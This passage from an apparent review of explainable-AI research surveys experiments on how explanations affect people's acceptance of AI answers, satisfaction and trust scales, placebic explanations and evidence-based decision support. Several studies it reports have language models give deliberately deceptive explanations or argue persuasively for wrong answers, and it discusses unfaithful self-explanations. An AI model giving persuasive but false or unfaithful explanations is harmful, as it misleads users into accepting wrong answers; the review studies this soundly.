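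Even the gain in accuracy is uncertain, since a simpler calculation in the same appendix gives it a 95% confidence interval of −2.6 to 17.0 points. The researchers report no direct test of the chain of thought against the answer alone, though accuracy with the chain of thought suggests that the result would have been similar. The study's best-supported finding about wrong answers is that one-sided arguments lead people to accept more of them than two-sided arguments do.

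An example in the paper suggests how a two-sided explanation might inform a reader. R1 had correctly solved an integral. The case against its answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, but didn't show that R1 had made any of them. A reader who noticed that these objections were hypothetical would have had some reason to accept the answer. Neither side of the explanation needed to describe how R1 had reached it. The format still starts from the AI's answer, unlike designs that show evidence for each option without recommending one.

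The benefit of a two-sided explanation may depend on what the user knows. When participants said they knew a problem's answer immediately, they judged R1's answer correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw only the answer and 61.5% when they also saw a two-sided explanation. When they thought they might solve the problem given time, the figures were 47.4% and 64.0%. These groups are small, so the pattern is only suggestive.

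Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which came from a model that had not produced the answer, and for 56.5% of R1's own chains of thought.

### Narratives of increasing persuasiveness

If explanations work mainly by persuasion, more persuasive wording should make people follow the AI more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Participants judged either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation from GPT-4o in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.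 Each person decided 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, so plain, fluent prose seems to have been persuasive by itself. The effect weakened with the extreme explanations, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off.

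Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. Acceptance of wrong predictions had risen at least as much as acceptance of right ones, which is persuasion without information. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

The lack of a gain in accuracy fits this account, but it does not prove that the explanations were harmless or useless. If people accept both the AI's correct answers and its incorrect ones 5 points more often, and the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. An experiment with 80 people for each kind of explanation could easily miss a gain that small.

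Earlier studies mostly found similar results. Marusich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations based on rules or features often did not improve decisions more than the prediction alone did. They also cite an exception, an experiment at a public art festival in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms.

### Better understanding without more agreement

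Explanations can also inform people about the model itself, which measures of acceptance do not capture. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into short narratives. They told it to cover only the inputs with the largest values and to write a plausible, fluent story of no more than eight sentences. The resulting explanations are selective, with SHAP ranking the causes and GPT-4 describing them.

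Members of the public found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, and data scientists in 77.8%. The researchers had told both groups whether each prediction was correct, so these figures cannot show whether the stories helped anyone detect mistakes.

In another survey, 68 people answered questions about a credit-scoring model, using a story for some applicants and a SHAP chart for others.

| Question | Correct with a story | Correct with a chart |
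|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reasons for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two inputs probably affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The first question favours the stories, because each story is already a summary in words. The second is better evidence of understanding, since it resembles a test of simulatability. The third difference was not statistically significant. When participants made their own lending decision, they agreed with the model 44.1% of the time with either format. They learned more about the model from the stories but were no more likely to agree with it, so a readable, selective explanation can inform people without persuading them.

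A story also has to be accurate, and a convincing one can contain mistakes. In the loan story printed in the paper, GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lived in their own house, although the data listed them as renting. Five of the data scientists complained that the stories relied on assumptions that might not be correct. Some of the other readers thought the stories covered too few factors.

### Deceptive explanations and unreliable advisers

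*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry et al., 2024) tested how deceptive and honest AI explanations affect people's judgments of information such as news headlines. Across 23,840 responses from 1,192 participants, deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest explanations did, and more than deceptive verdicts without an explanation. Explanations can therefore make people worse at telling true from false, not just fail to help. The researchers made these explanations deceptive on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary explanations have the same effect.

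People might protect themselves by learning from experience which systems to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four experiments. In the third, 420 students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice from an AI on five of them. On the first four, the AI argued for the correct answer every time or for the wrong one every time. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the AI argued that the student was wrong. Among students who discussed the questions with the AI, the following shares gave up their correct answer:

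| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row was not statistically significant. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the AI's influence. An earlier experiment without feedback ended with a question the students were unsure about, and the AI changed about 90% of their answers regardless of its track record. Jones and colleagues point out that people who ask an AI for advice often get no prompt feedback, because they ask about things they do not know and the consequences may take years to appear.

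Other students in the third experiment received only a one-line hint that named an answer. Conversations changed 42% of students' final answers and hints changed 17%. Since the AI was always wrong about that question, the arguments increased over-reliance.

Arguments can also help people tell true answers from false ones if they know something about the subject. In the first two experiments, the opening conversation was about a question the student felt confident answering. When the AI disagreed, it changed the student's answer 84% of the time when arguing for the truth and 57% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. This difference did not appear when students were unsure of their answer or when the AI gave only hints. The researchers told the AI to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to lie, so the rates for ordinary assistants may be lower.

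### Selection that reduced over-reliance

The strongest evidence for human-like selection comes from *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that was wrong about half of the 20 reviews they saw. LIME highlighted the ten words that had influenced the model most. In the selective version, the system greyed out the highlighted words it predicted people would consider irrelevant, based on which words earlier participants had said mattered in a few sample reviews.

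| | Accepted right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten words highlighted | 93.6% | 44.4% | 49.2 | 74.6% |
| Irrelevant words greyed out | 95.1% | 31.5% | 63.6 | 81.8% |

(The first column follows from how often participants agreed with the model overall, 69.0% and 63.3%.) Over-reliance fell by 12.9 points with no loss of trust in correct predictions. By the definition used here, selection made the explanation more informative.

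The result came from two groups that saw randomly chosen reviews. Selection had no significant effect in two other groups, which saw a fixed set of 20. It also did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance in an earlier study of 118 people, where the system based its selection on each user's own opinions. That study used the same fixed set, and Lai and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant effect to the choice of reviews, since most of the participants' mistakes concerned two of them. This explanation is plausible, but another experiment would have to confirm it.

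Their analysis suggests why selection helped. When the model was wrong, some of the words it had relied on had nothing to do with a film's quality. Greying these out raised the share of highlighted words that pointed to the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. The earlier participants knew what a favourable review sounds like, and the selection passed some of that knowledge on to users. Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work if the people consulted knew little about the task.

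Selection therefore improved decisions by playing down words that had contributed to the model's mistakes. The selective version was arguably less faithful to the model, although the grey words remained visible. The punctuation heat map was an extreme case, because it helped users without showing how the program worked.

The method might grey out the postcode in an explanation of the first lender's model, since many people would consider it irrelevant to whether someone repays a loan. A loan officer might then make better decisions about applicants. But a refused applicant or a regulator who wanted to know the reason for the refusal would find the decisive factor greyed out. Lai and colleagues acknowledge a fundamental tension between selectivity and faithfulness. Where faithfulness is critical, they suggest leaving the original explanation intact and highlighting the relevant parts.

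It is also uncertain whether people generally find selective explanations more appealing. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared six styles of explanation for decisions such as loan refusals. Contrastive explanations, which cited only a few causes, were not generally the easiest to understand or the most preferred. Preferences varied with the person and the situation. The study collected ratings and did not test whether any style led to better decisions.

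### Right answers and faithful explanations

Most of these experiments vary whether the AI's answer is right, but few vary whether its explanation is faithful. An explanation can be unfaithful even when the answer is right. A user who accepted Claude's answer to 36 + 59, for example, would have judged correctly but still had a false idea of how the model adds. Marusich and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4o's narratives reflected what had driven its predictions. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. One exception is Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment with law students, in which the researchers had built the biased bail program themselves and knew what each explanation left out.

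Martens and colleagues showed people images that a model had misclassified, such as a lighthouse labelled a missile. Blurring the cloud in that picture changed the label. To explain the errors, GPT-4 wrote one set of stories using the results of such tests and another set without them. For the lighthouse, it suggested that the cloud looked like a missile's trail when it had the results, and that the lighthouse's long shape looked like a missile when it didn't. The test results made GPT-4's stories only a little more convincing. Participants found the stories at least as convincing as their own explanations 75.4% of the time when GPT-4 had the results and 66.8% of the time when it didn't.

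Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and others with a similar result. People who each saw only one kind of explanation rated answers as equally trustworthy whether the explanations were unfaithful or genuine.

A fuller experiment would pair both right and wrong answers with both faithful and unfaithful explanations of similar length and style. Participants would decide whether to accept each answer and predict what the model would do if a particular input changed. The researchers would need to know in advance which factors decide the model's answers, which is easy with a short program like the one used for bail decisions and much harder with a large language model.

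## What satisfaction and trust scales measure

An experiment like that takes much more work than asking users what they think of an explanation. Many researchers ask users with two questionnaires that Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues assembled in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), one measuring satisfaction with an explanation and the other measuring trust in the system. Recent papers still use the satisfaction scale, including *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026).

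### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the AI system. Participants work with the system, receive one or more explanations, and then respond to eight statements on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In shortened form, the statements are:

1. From the explanation, I understand how the tool works.
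2. The explanation is satisfying.
3. It has sufficient detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells me how to use the tool.
6. It is useful to my goals.
7. It shows me how accurate the tool is.
8. It lets me judge when to trust the tool and when not to.

Hoffman and his co-authors began with nine statements, which 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers rated as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many raters found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, so Hoffman and his co-authors dropped it. Average agreement on the statements ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across different groups of raters, on a scale from −1 to 1. They considered this reasonably high, although a published guideline recommends at least 0.50. Responses to the different statements also tended to correlate (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86, where 1 is the maximum).

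Only one of their tests compared explanations of different quality. Eight volunteers from the researchers' own institute rated "good" and "bad" explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < 0.08). A scale with eight statements has a maximum of 40 points, so the volunteers must have used a different version.

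The bad explanations were sparse and included irrelevant details as well as false statements, so the test cannot show which of these faults lowered the scores. In one bad explanation, computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up where earlier hurricanes from the same starting point usually went, whereas in the good version they calculate how air moves between many small regions. A reader who knew nothing about forecasting might find the bad explanation satisfying. The researchers would have needed false explanations as clear and detailed as the true ones to find out whether ratings depend on accuracy.

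### The trust scale and tests of understanding

The trust scale also has eight statements and the same five responses. Users say whether they:

- are confident in the tool;
- find its outputs predictable;
- can count on it to be correct all the time;
- feel safe relying on it for the right answers;
- find it quick;
- are wary of it;
- think it can do better than a novice human;
- like using it to make decisions.

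Most of the statements come from a questionnaire for people learning to use cruise control. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reversed the scores for wariness so that a higher total meant more trust. Hoffman and his co-authors did not test the scale themselves. They argued that it must be reliable and valid because it overlaps with older scales, some of which had passed such tests. They intended it for people with considerable experience with a system, not for someone who has just read a first explanation, and recommended using it repeatedly during a study.

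None of the eight statements mentions an explanation. A high total is also not always desirable. Hoffman and his co-authors want users to trust a system when trust is warranted and distrust it otherwise. A user who knows that a tool is wrong a quarter of the time should disagree that it is correct all the time, so she will score lower than someone who thinks it never fails.

The researchers distinguish satisfaction and trust from the user's mental model, meaning the user's understanding of how the system works. They hypothesise that satisfying explanations improve the mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Testing this requires measuring each one separately. To measure the mental model, they suggest tasks such as drawing a diagram of the system or predicting its outputs. In a later version of the paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), they add that people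 may say they are satisfied even when their understanding is flawed.

It is unclear where faithfulness fits in this scheme. Hoffman's (2019) talk slides list "veridicality or fidelity" among the criteria for a good explanation, but not among the judgments that make up user satisfaction. The papers also include a checklist for independent researchers to judge whether an explanation is good, but it has no question about fidelity.

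### Why ratings cannot detect unfaithfulness

Suppose two lenders each tell an applicant, "We refused you because you recently missed a payment." The first lender's model would have approved her if not for her postcode. The second lender's program refuses everyone who has recently missed a payment and approves everyone else. The explanation is true of the second lender but misleads her about the first. If she sees only the refusal and the explanation, she has no reason to rate the two explanations differently.

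More statements or participants would not solve this problem. She would answer the new statements from the same information, and a larger sample would only give a more precise average of ratings that do not depend on the truth.

On the satisfaction scale, the applicant can judge whether the sentence satisfies her and has as much detail as she wants. She will also believe that she understands how the model works, but she will be wrong about the first lender's model.

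The wording "seems complete" refers to how an explanation appears to a reader, who may notice that it leaves one of her questions unanswered but is unlikely to notice the absence of a factor that never occurred to her. *Position* (Dodge and Burnett, 2020) gives an example of how an explanation could seem better by leaving something out. A program predicts that a defendant will probably reoffend, with the explanation that its training data included 80 similar people, of whom 20 reoffended. The explanation undermines the prediction, since 60 of them did not. An alternative version that mentions only the 20 no longer contradicts the prediction, and a reader who sees only this version has no way of knowing about the other 60.

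Whether an explanation tells the applicant how to use the tool, or is useful to her goals, depends partly on what happens when she acts on it. If she clears her payment record and reapplies, the first lender will refuse her again and the other will approve her. Her ratings might differ then, but researchers usually collect them long before she could learn the outcome.

The statement about accuracy asks users to judge whether the tool's outputs are right, not whether the explanation is true. A short explanation of one decision also contains little information about accuracy, so users who agree with the statement may be going by how sensible the reasons sound. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them, whatever its actual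 accuracy.

The last statement is about knowing when to trust the tool. The applicant will feel equally able to judge this in both cases, but she will judge it badly for the first lender.

The argument assumes that the true and false explanations are equally convincing and that the user cannot check them. Otherwise, ratings may differ. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), some participants saw explanations that matched the model closely and others saw random ones. When the model was right 76% of the time, people's behaviour showed the most trust with the faithful explanations and the most mistrust with the random ones. Random explanations often look like nonsense, so people can object to them. But a faithful explanation can look like nonsense too, if the model relied on something strange. In such cases ratings depend on plausibility, which may not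 match faithfulness.

### Explanations that contain no information

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives the hearer no new information. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they found that people would accept an uninformative reason for a request if the request caused them little inconvenience.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this also happens with computers. Participants used a program that recommended food, with real explanations, placebic explanations or none. The study found that placebic explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones, but with 30 people in three groups, it could easily have missed a difference.

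Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger study that also measured what people learned. They asked 189 people to choose the age at which someone should start claiming a US Social Security pension to receive the most money in total. After each of ten practice cases, participants saw the best answer. A third of the participants also received a placebic explanation, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. Another third received what the researchers called an actionable explanation, for example that this person will live a long time and should file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

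On the test, people's answers were off by an average of 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 years after placebic ones and 2.87 years after none. The error after actionable explanations was significantly lower than after placebic ones (p = 0.0025), but not significantly lower than after none (p = 0.07). However, the actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy.

The evidence is mixed for the abstract's claim that users found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying. Participants were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whichever kind of explanation it gave, but that rating averaged three statements, two of which were about enjoying the agent rather than its explanations. A separate rating of how much the explanations helped was inconclusive, because the researchers could establish neither a difference (p = 0.09) nor equality.

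People who rated the explanations as more helpful also made smaller errors on the test (a correlation of −0.32). This correlation may not support the use of ratings, because participants had seen their test results before they answered the questionnaire. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that people thought better of the explanations when they had done well.

These studies show that people can be satisfied with an explanation that teaches them nothing. They do not test faithfulness directly, because the placebic explanations were true. Filing at 70 was the best choice, but the explanation gave no reason why.

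### Preferring the less helpful explanation

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, recommended an answer and explained it either by listing the main ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar meals. In the main experiment, 65 people used both kinds of explanation.

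| | List of ingredients | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Preferred this version | 63% | 37% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and most of them preferred that version, but they caught significantly more of its mistakes when it showed similar meals. The questions had only two answers, so acceptance rates can be calculated from how often people answered correctly. With the list, people accepted 81% of the AI's right answers and 52% of its wrong ones, a gap of 29 points. With similar meals, they accepted 78% and 37%, a gap of 41 points. Choosing between the designs by trust or preference would therefore have favored the list, even though it left people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the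 experiment and got the same main results.

Ratings of helpfulness can mislead in the same way. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam answers, participants judged 55.8% of answers correctly when they had found the chain of thought helpful and 66.7% when they had not. With two-sided explanations, they were more accurate when they had found the explanation helpful.

### False explanations on their own and side by side

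Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, came closer to testing faithfulness. They asked 99 people to imagine being a reporter who uses an AI to write headlines. Participants read responses from language models and rated each one, from 1 to 5, on whether it made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. The 11 types of response included some in which the researchers had told the model to give a false explanation for its headline.

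Average trust ratings were close to 4 for all the types and did not differ significantly (p = 0.60). But when participants ranked the responses side by side, they placed the deliberately false explanations significantly lower than the ordinary ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may recognise misleading replies when they can compare them but are poor at catching deception in a single reply. The researchers expect the individual ratings to be closer to real life, where people normally see one response at a time.

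The researchers acknowledge an important limitation. They assumed that the ordinary explanations reflected how the model had chosen its headlines, but self-explanations often do not. So the experiment compared explanations meant to be false with explanations of unknown faithfulness. The rankings also do not show that people can detect unfaithfulness by comparing explanations. An explanation meant to be false may sound wrong, and participants could have noticed this without knowing anything about how the model worked.

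Unfaithful explanations do not always increase trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

The effect of ordinary explanations on trust also varies. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that scores on another trust questionnaire rose with all three formats tested. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of programs that act on beliefs, desires and intentions, full explanations produced less trust than no explanation. Explanations that compared the program's action with an alternative produced more trust than full ones, but people did not consistently prefer them. Trust and preference can therefore differ, whether or not either tracks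 faithfulness.

### What the scales are good for

Hoffman and his co-authors never claimed that their satisfaction scale measured faithfulness, so it would be unfair to criticise the scale for not doing so. They recommended combining several kinds of measure. Satisfaction also matters because it can affect whether people use a tool. Hoffman and his co-authors note that developers of early medical diagnosis programs built some of the first AI systems that gave explanations after finding that doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. They also suggest that the most powerful test of a system may be how easily people can be persuaded to adopt it.

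Low scores are useful too, because an explanation that most readers say they don't understand has probably failed, however faithful it is. High scores are harder to interpret, because an explanation can satisfy people even if it is false. People may then adopt the tool because they misunderstand how it works. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, warn that pursuing satisfaction too far could produce explanations that persuade users instead of interpreting the system. They recommend measuring fidelity separately.

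### Two companion measures

Researchers can supplement the ratings with a simulatability test, in which users predict the model's outputs. If the first lender's applicant believed its explanation, she would predict approval with a clean payment record, and running the model would show that she was wrong. The test checks her belief against the model, which a questionnaire cannot do. It can reveal the error only if the test cases vary something the explanation got wrong.

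Predictions take much more time than ratings. Dodge and Burnett describe a study in which participants had two hours and predicted a game-playing AI's action at only 14 points. Some predictions were so easy that nearly everyone got them right without an explanation, and others were so hard that almost nobody got them right with one. Neither kind helped distinguish good explanations from bad ones. It was also hard to give partial credit for nearly right predictions.

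Results from tests in which people predict an AI's output may not apply to ordinary use, because the task requires them to study the AI's explanations. When Buçinca and colleagues had 183 people predict the simulated AI's answers, most preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, the reverse of the preference in the main experiment. People predicted the answers equally accurately with both kinds of explanation, so this test would also not have revealed the difference in how many mistakes people caught.

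Researchers can also plant false explanations among true ones and measure whether users detect them. Hoffman and his co-authors list a similar exercise, the "glitch detector" task, in which people look for errors in an explanation. Researchers would also have to count how often users reject true explanations, since some users may be suspicious of all of them.

If the false explanations are as convincing as the true ones, users who see only the text can do no better than chance at telling them apart. They need something to check the explanation against, such as a copy of the model they can run or a record of its past decisions. The test then measures whether an explanation and the means of checking it are together enough to protect people from false explanations.

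Planting false explanations is as demanding as running an experiment that compares faithful and unfaithful ones, because researchers must first know what decided each output. They must also deceive participants during the study. The results cover only the kinds of falsehood the researchers planted.

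## Evidence for and against in place of a recommendation

Most of the experiments described so far gave people an AI's answer and tested whether an explanation helped them judge it. Tim Miller, whose review urged researchers to study how people explain things, has since argued that people may make better decisions without the AI's answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes tools that show evidence for and against the options a person is considering and leave the choice to them. He calls this hypothesis-driven decision support, or evaluative AI.

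### Bluster and Prudence

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you which decision they think is right, even when they are unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, offers evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. But he expects that in practice users will often choose the tool that makes less work for them, even if it leads to worse decisions.

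Current tools work like Bluster. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "recommend and defend". Miller argues that it makes people fixate on one answer. Those who trust the machine accept its mistakes, and those who distrust it reject good advice. Explanations do little to help because they give only reasons for the recommended option and against the others. A doctor who suspects a different disease can ask why the AI did not choose it, but she will hear only reasons against it.

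The doctor wants to know what is causing the patient's symptoms, but an explanation of a recommendation describes what caused the AI's output. Miller would rather have the AI support the doctor's own reasoning. He draws on research on how experts use intuition to narrow down the options and then look for evidence about each one.

One study he cites found that trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The most successful trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good argument for showing people contrary evidence but a weaker one for withholding recommendations, since a recommendation could serve as the initial conclusion if the tool then showed the case against it.

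Miller illustrates his proposal with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, without indicating which is most likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then look at the evidence for another diagnosis.

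He recommends this design for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options, rather than for every decision. He concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

### Weight of evidence

To show evidence on both sides, a tool needs a way to decide which side each fact belongs on and how much it counts. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted a measure called weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good had popularised decades earlier:

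woe(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

Here h is a hypothesis, such as a disease, and e is a piece of evidence, such as a symptom. P(e | h) is the probability of the symptom in someone who has the disease, and P(e | not h) is its probability in someone who does not. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of 0 means the symptom is equally common in people with and without the disease.

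Suppose a patient has a fever and a cough. The table uses natural logarithms and assumes the two symptoms occur independently, both among people with the disease and among people without it.

| Symptom | Probability with the disease | Probability without it | Ratio | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | +1.10 |
| Cough | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.5 | +0.41 |

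The tool can add the weights because adding the logarithms of ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios. If the symptoms were not independent, the tool would have to calculate the weight of the cough among people with a fever.

A weight does not say how likely the disease is, because that also depends on how common it is. The two combine as follows:

log odds after the evidence = log odds before + weight of evidence

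Suppose a third of similar patients have the disease, so the odds before considering the symptoms are 1 to 2. The fever triples the odds to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. The cough then halves them to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. The disease could still be the most likely of several, so a conventional tool might recommend that diagnosis and explain it by the fever, which is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. This explanation would be true, but it would leave out the cough, which makes the disease less likely than not.

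Alvarez-Melis and colleagues keep the starting odds separate from the evidence because people, including experts, often neglect those odds. Even so, seven of the ten machine-learning practitioners in their user study struggled with the idea. Some participants also confused a negative weight with a negative value of the input itself, and two answered questions wrongly as a result.

### Judging house prices

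The best evidence for Miller's proposal comes from an experiment he helped run. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. A model had classified the same houses, and the researchers chose the 12 so that it was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's answer with the weights of evidence for that answer. Another saw the same weights but not the answer they referred to. The hypothesis-driven group saw the weights for all three prices and no recommendation.

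Participants divided 100 points among the three prices to show how likely they thought each one was. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over the questions. Someone who is 80% confident scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong, so lower scores are better.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Gap (points) |
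|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence for it | 0.290 | 17.8% | 73.9% | 8.3 |
| The same evidence without the answer | 0.295 | 41.3% | 54.2% | 4.5 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.267 | 24.4% | 53.3% | 22.3 |

Under-reliance is how often people disagreed with the model when it was right. The gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones is 100 minus the sum of under-reliance and over-reliance. For the two groups that never saw the model's answer, the reliance figures measure only whether people reached the same answer as the model.

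By this measure, evidence for all three prices informed people much better than a recommendation did. Over-reliance fell by about 21 points, while under-reliance rose by less than 7. The hypothesis-driven group took no longer than the other two and had significantly better Brier scores, but the improvement was small. Someone who was 50% confident in every answer would score 0.25 whether right or wrong, which is better than all three groups' averages.

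The experiment also changed two things at once. The hypothesis-driven group got no recommendation, and it saw evidence about three prices while the others saw evidence about only one. The extra evidence may have helped more than the lack of a recommendation. A fourth group that saw both the recommendation and all the evidence would have helped separate the two effects.

Participants could also work out the model's hidden recommendation by adding up the evidence. Le and colleagues point out that when all the options are equally common in the model's data, as they were here, the model's choice is the option with the highest total weight.

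In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices. Those in the hypothesis-driven group referred to the model's evidence more often than the others, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone in the group chose medium, but the house was in the high bracket. The model's assessment was wrong, although the display had reported it accurately.

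Other experiments had mixed results. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement in people's decisions and little engagement with the evidence, as Miller had feared. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave clinicians contrasting explanations and found that experienced users became more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced users benefited less, perhaps because weighing both sides demanded too much of them.

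### Five designs compared

A more recent experiment included the combination missing from the house-price study. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, recruited 320 people and analysed the results of 290. Participants saw sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and judged whether a particular theme was present. They did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it. One group had no help, and the others had one of four kinds of AI support. The support drew on prepared output from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time.

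The researchers separated two aspects of people's judgement. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell sets with the theme from sets without it. The decision criterion is how much evidence they require before saying that the theme is there:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is how often someone says yes when the theme is present, F is how often they say yes when it is absent, and Z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose Ann says yes to 84% of the sets with the theme and 50% of those without it, while Ben says yes to 50% and 16%. Both have a sensitivity of 1, and if half the sets have the theme, both are right 67% of the time. But Ann's criterion is −0.5 and Ben's is +0.5, so Ann raises more false alarms and misses fewer themes than Ben.

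Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups. The criterion did:

| Support | Criterion compared with no AI | p |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 | < 0.001 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, with no recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

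All three designs with a recommendation made people more willing to say that a theme was present, and the one with an explanation had the largest effect. Tools for exploring alternatives did not prevent the shift. This supports Miller's claim that a recommendation affects how people weigh evidence, even when they can see other possibilities. The evidence that removing the recommendation solves the problem is weaker, because the estimates for the hypothesis-driven design (−0.09) and the recommendation alone (−0.19) are close together and each has a standard error of 0.06.

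A lower criterion can be better or worse, depending on the task. The baseline in Benk and Miller's analysis was 1.16, which means that people were very reluctant to say yes. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and half the sets have the theme, the ideal criterion is 0, and the recommendations moved people towards it. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and give the example of a forensic analyst who needs less evidence to name a suspect. There the shift could be dangerous, because the analyst might accuse an innocent person.

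Benk and Miller also suggest that recommendations discourage people from improving their own judgement. Their results provide little support for this, since sensitivity improved significantly in every group between practice and test, though most in the hypothesis-driven group. That group was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

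### Trauma care under time pressure

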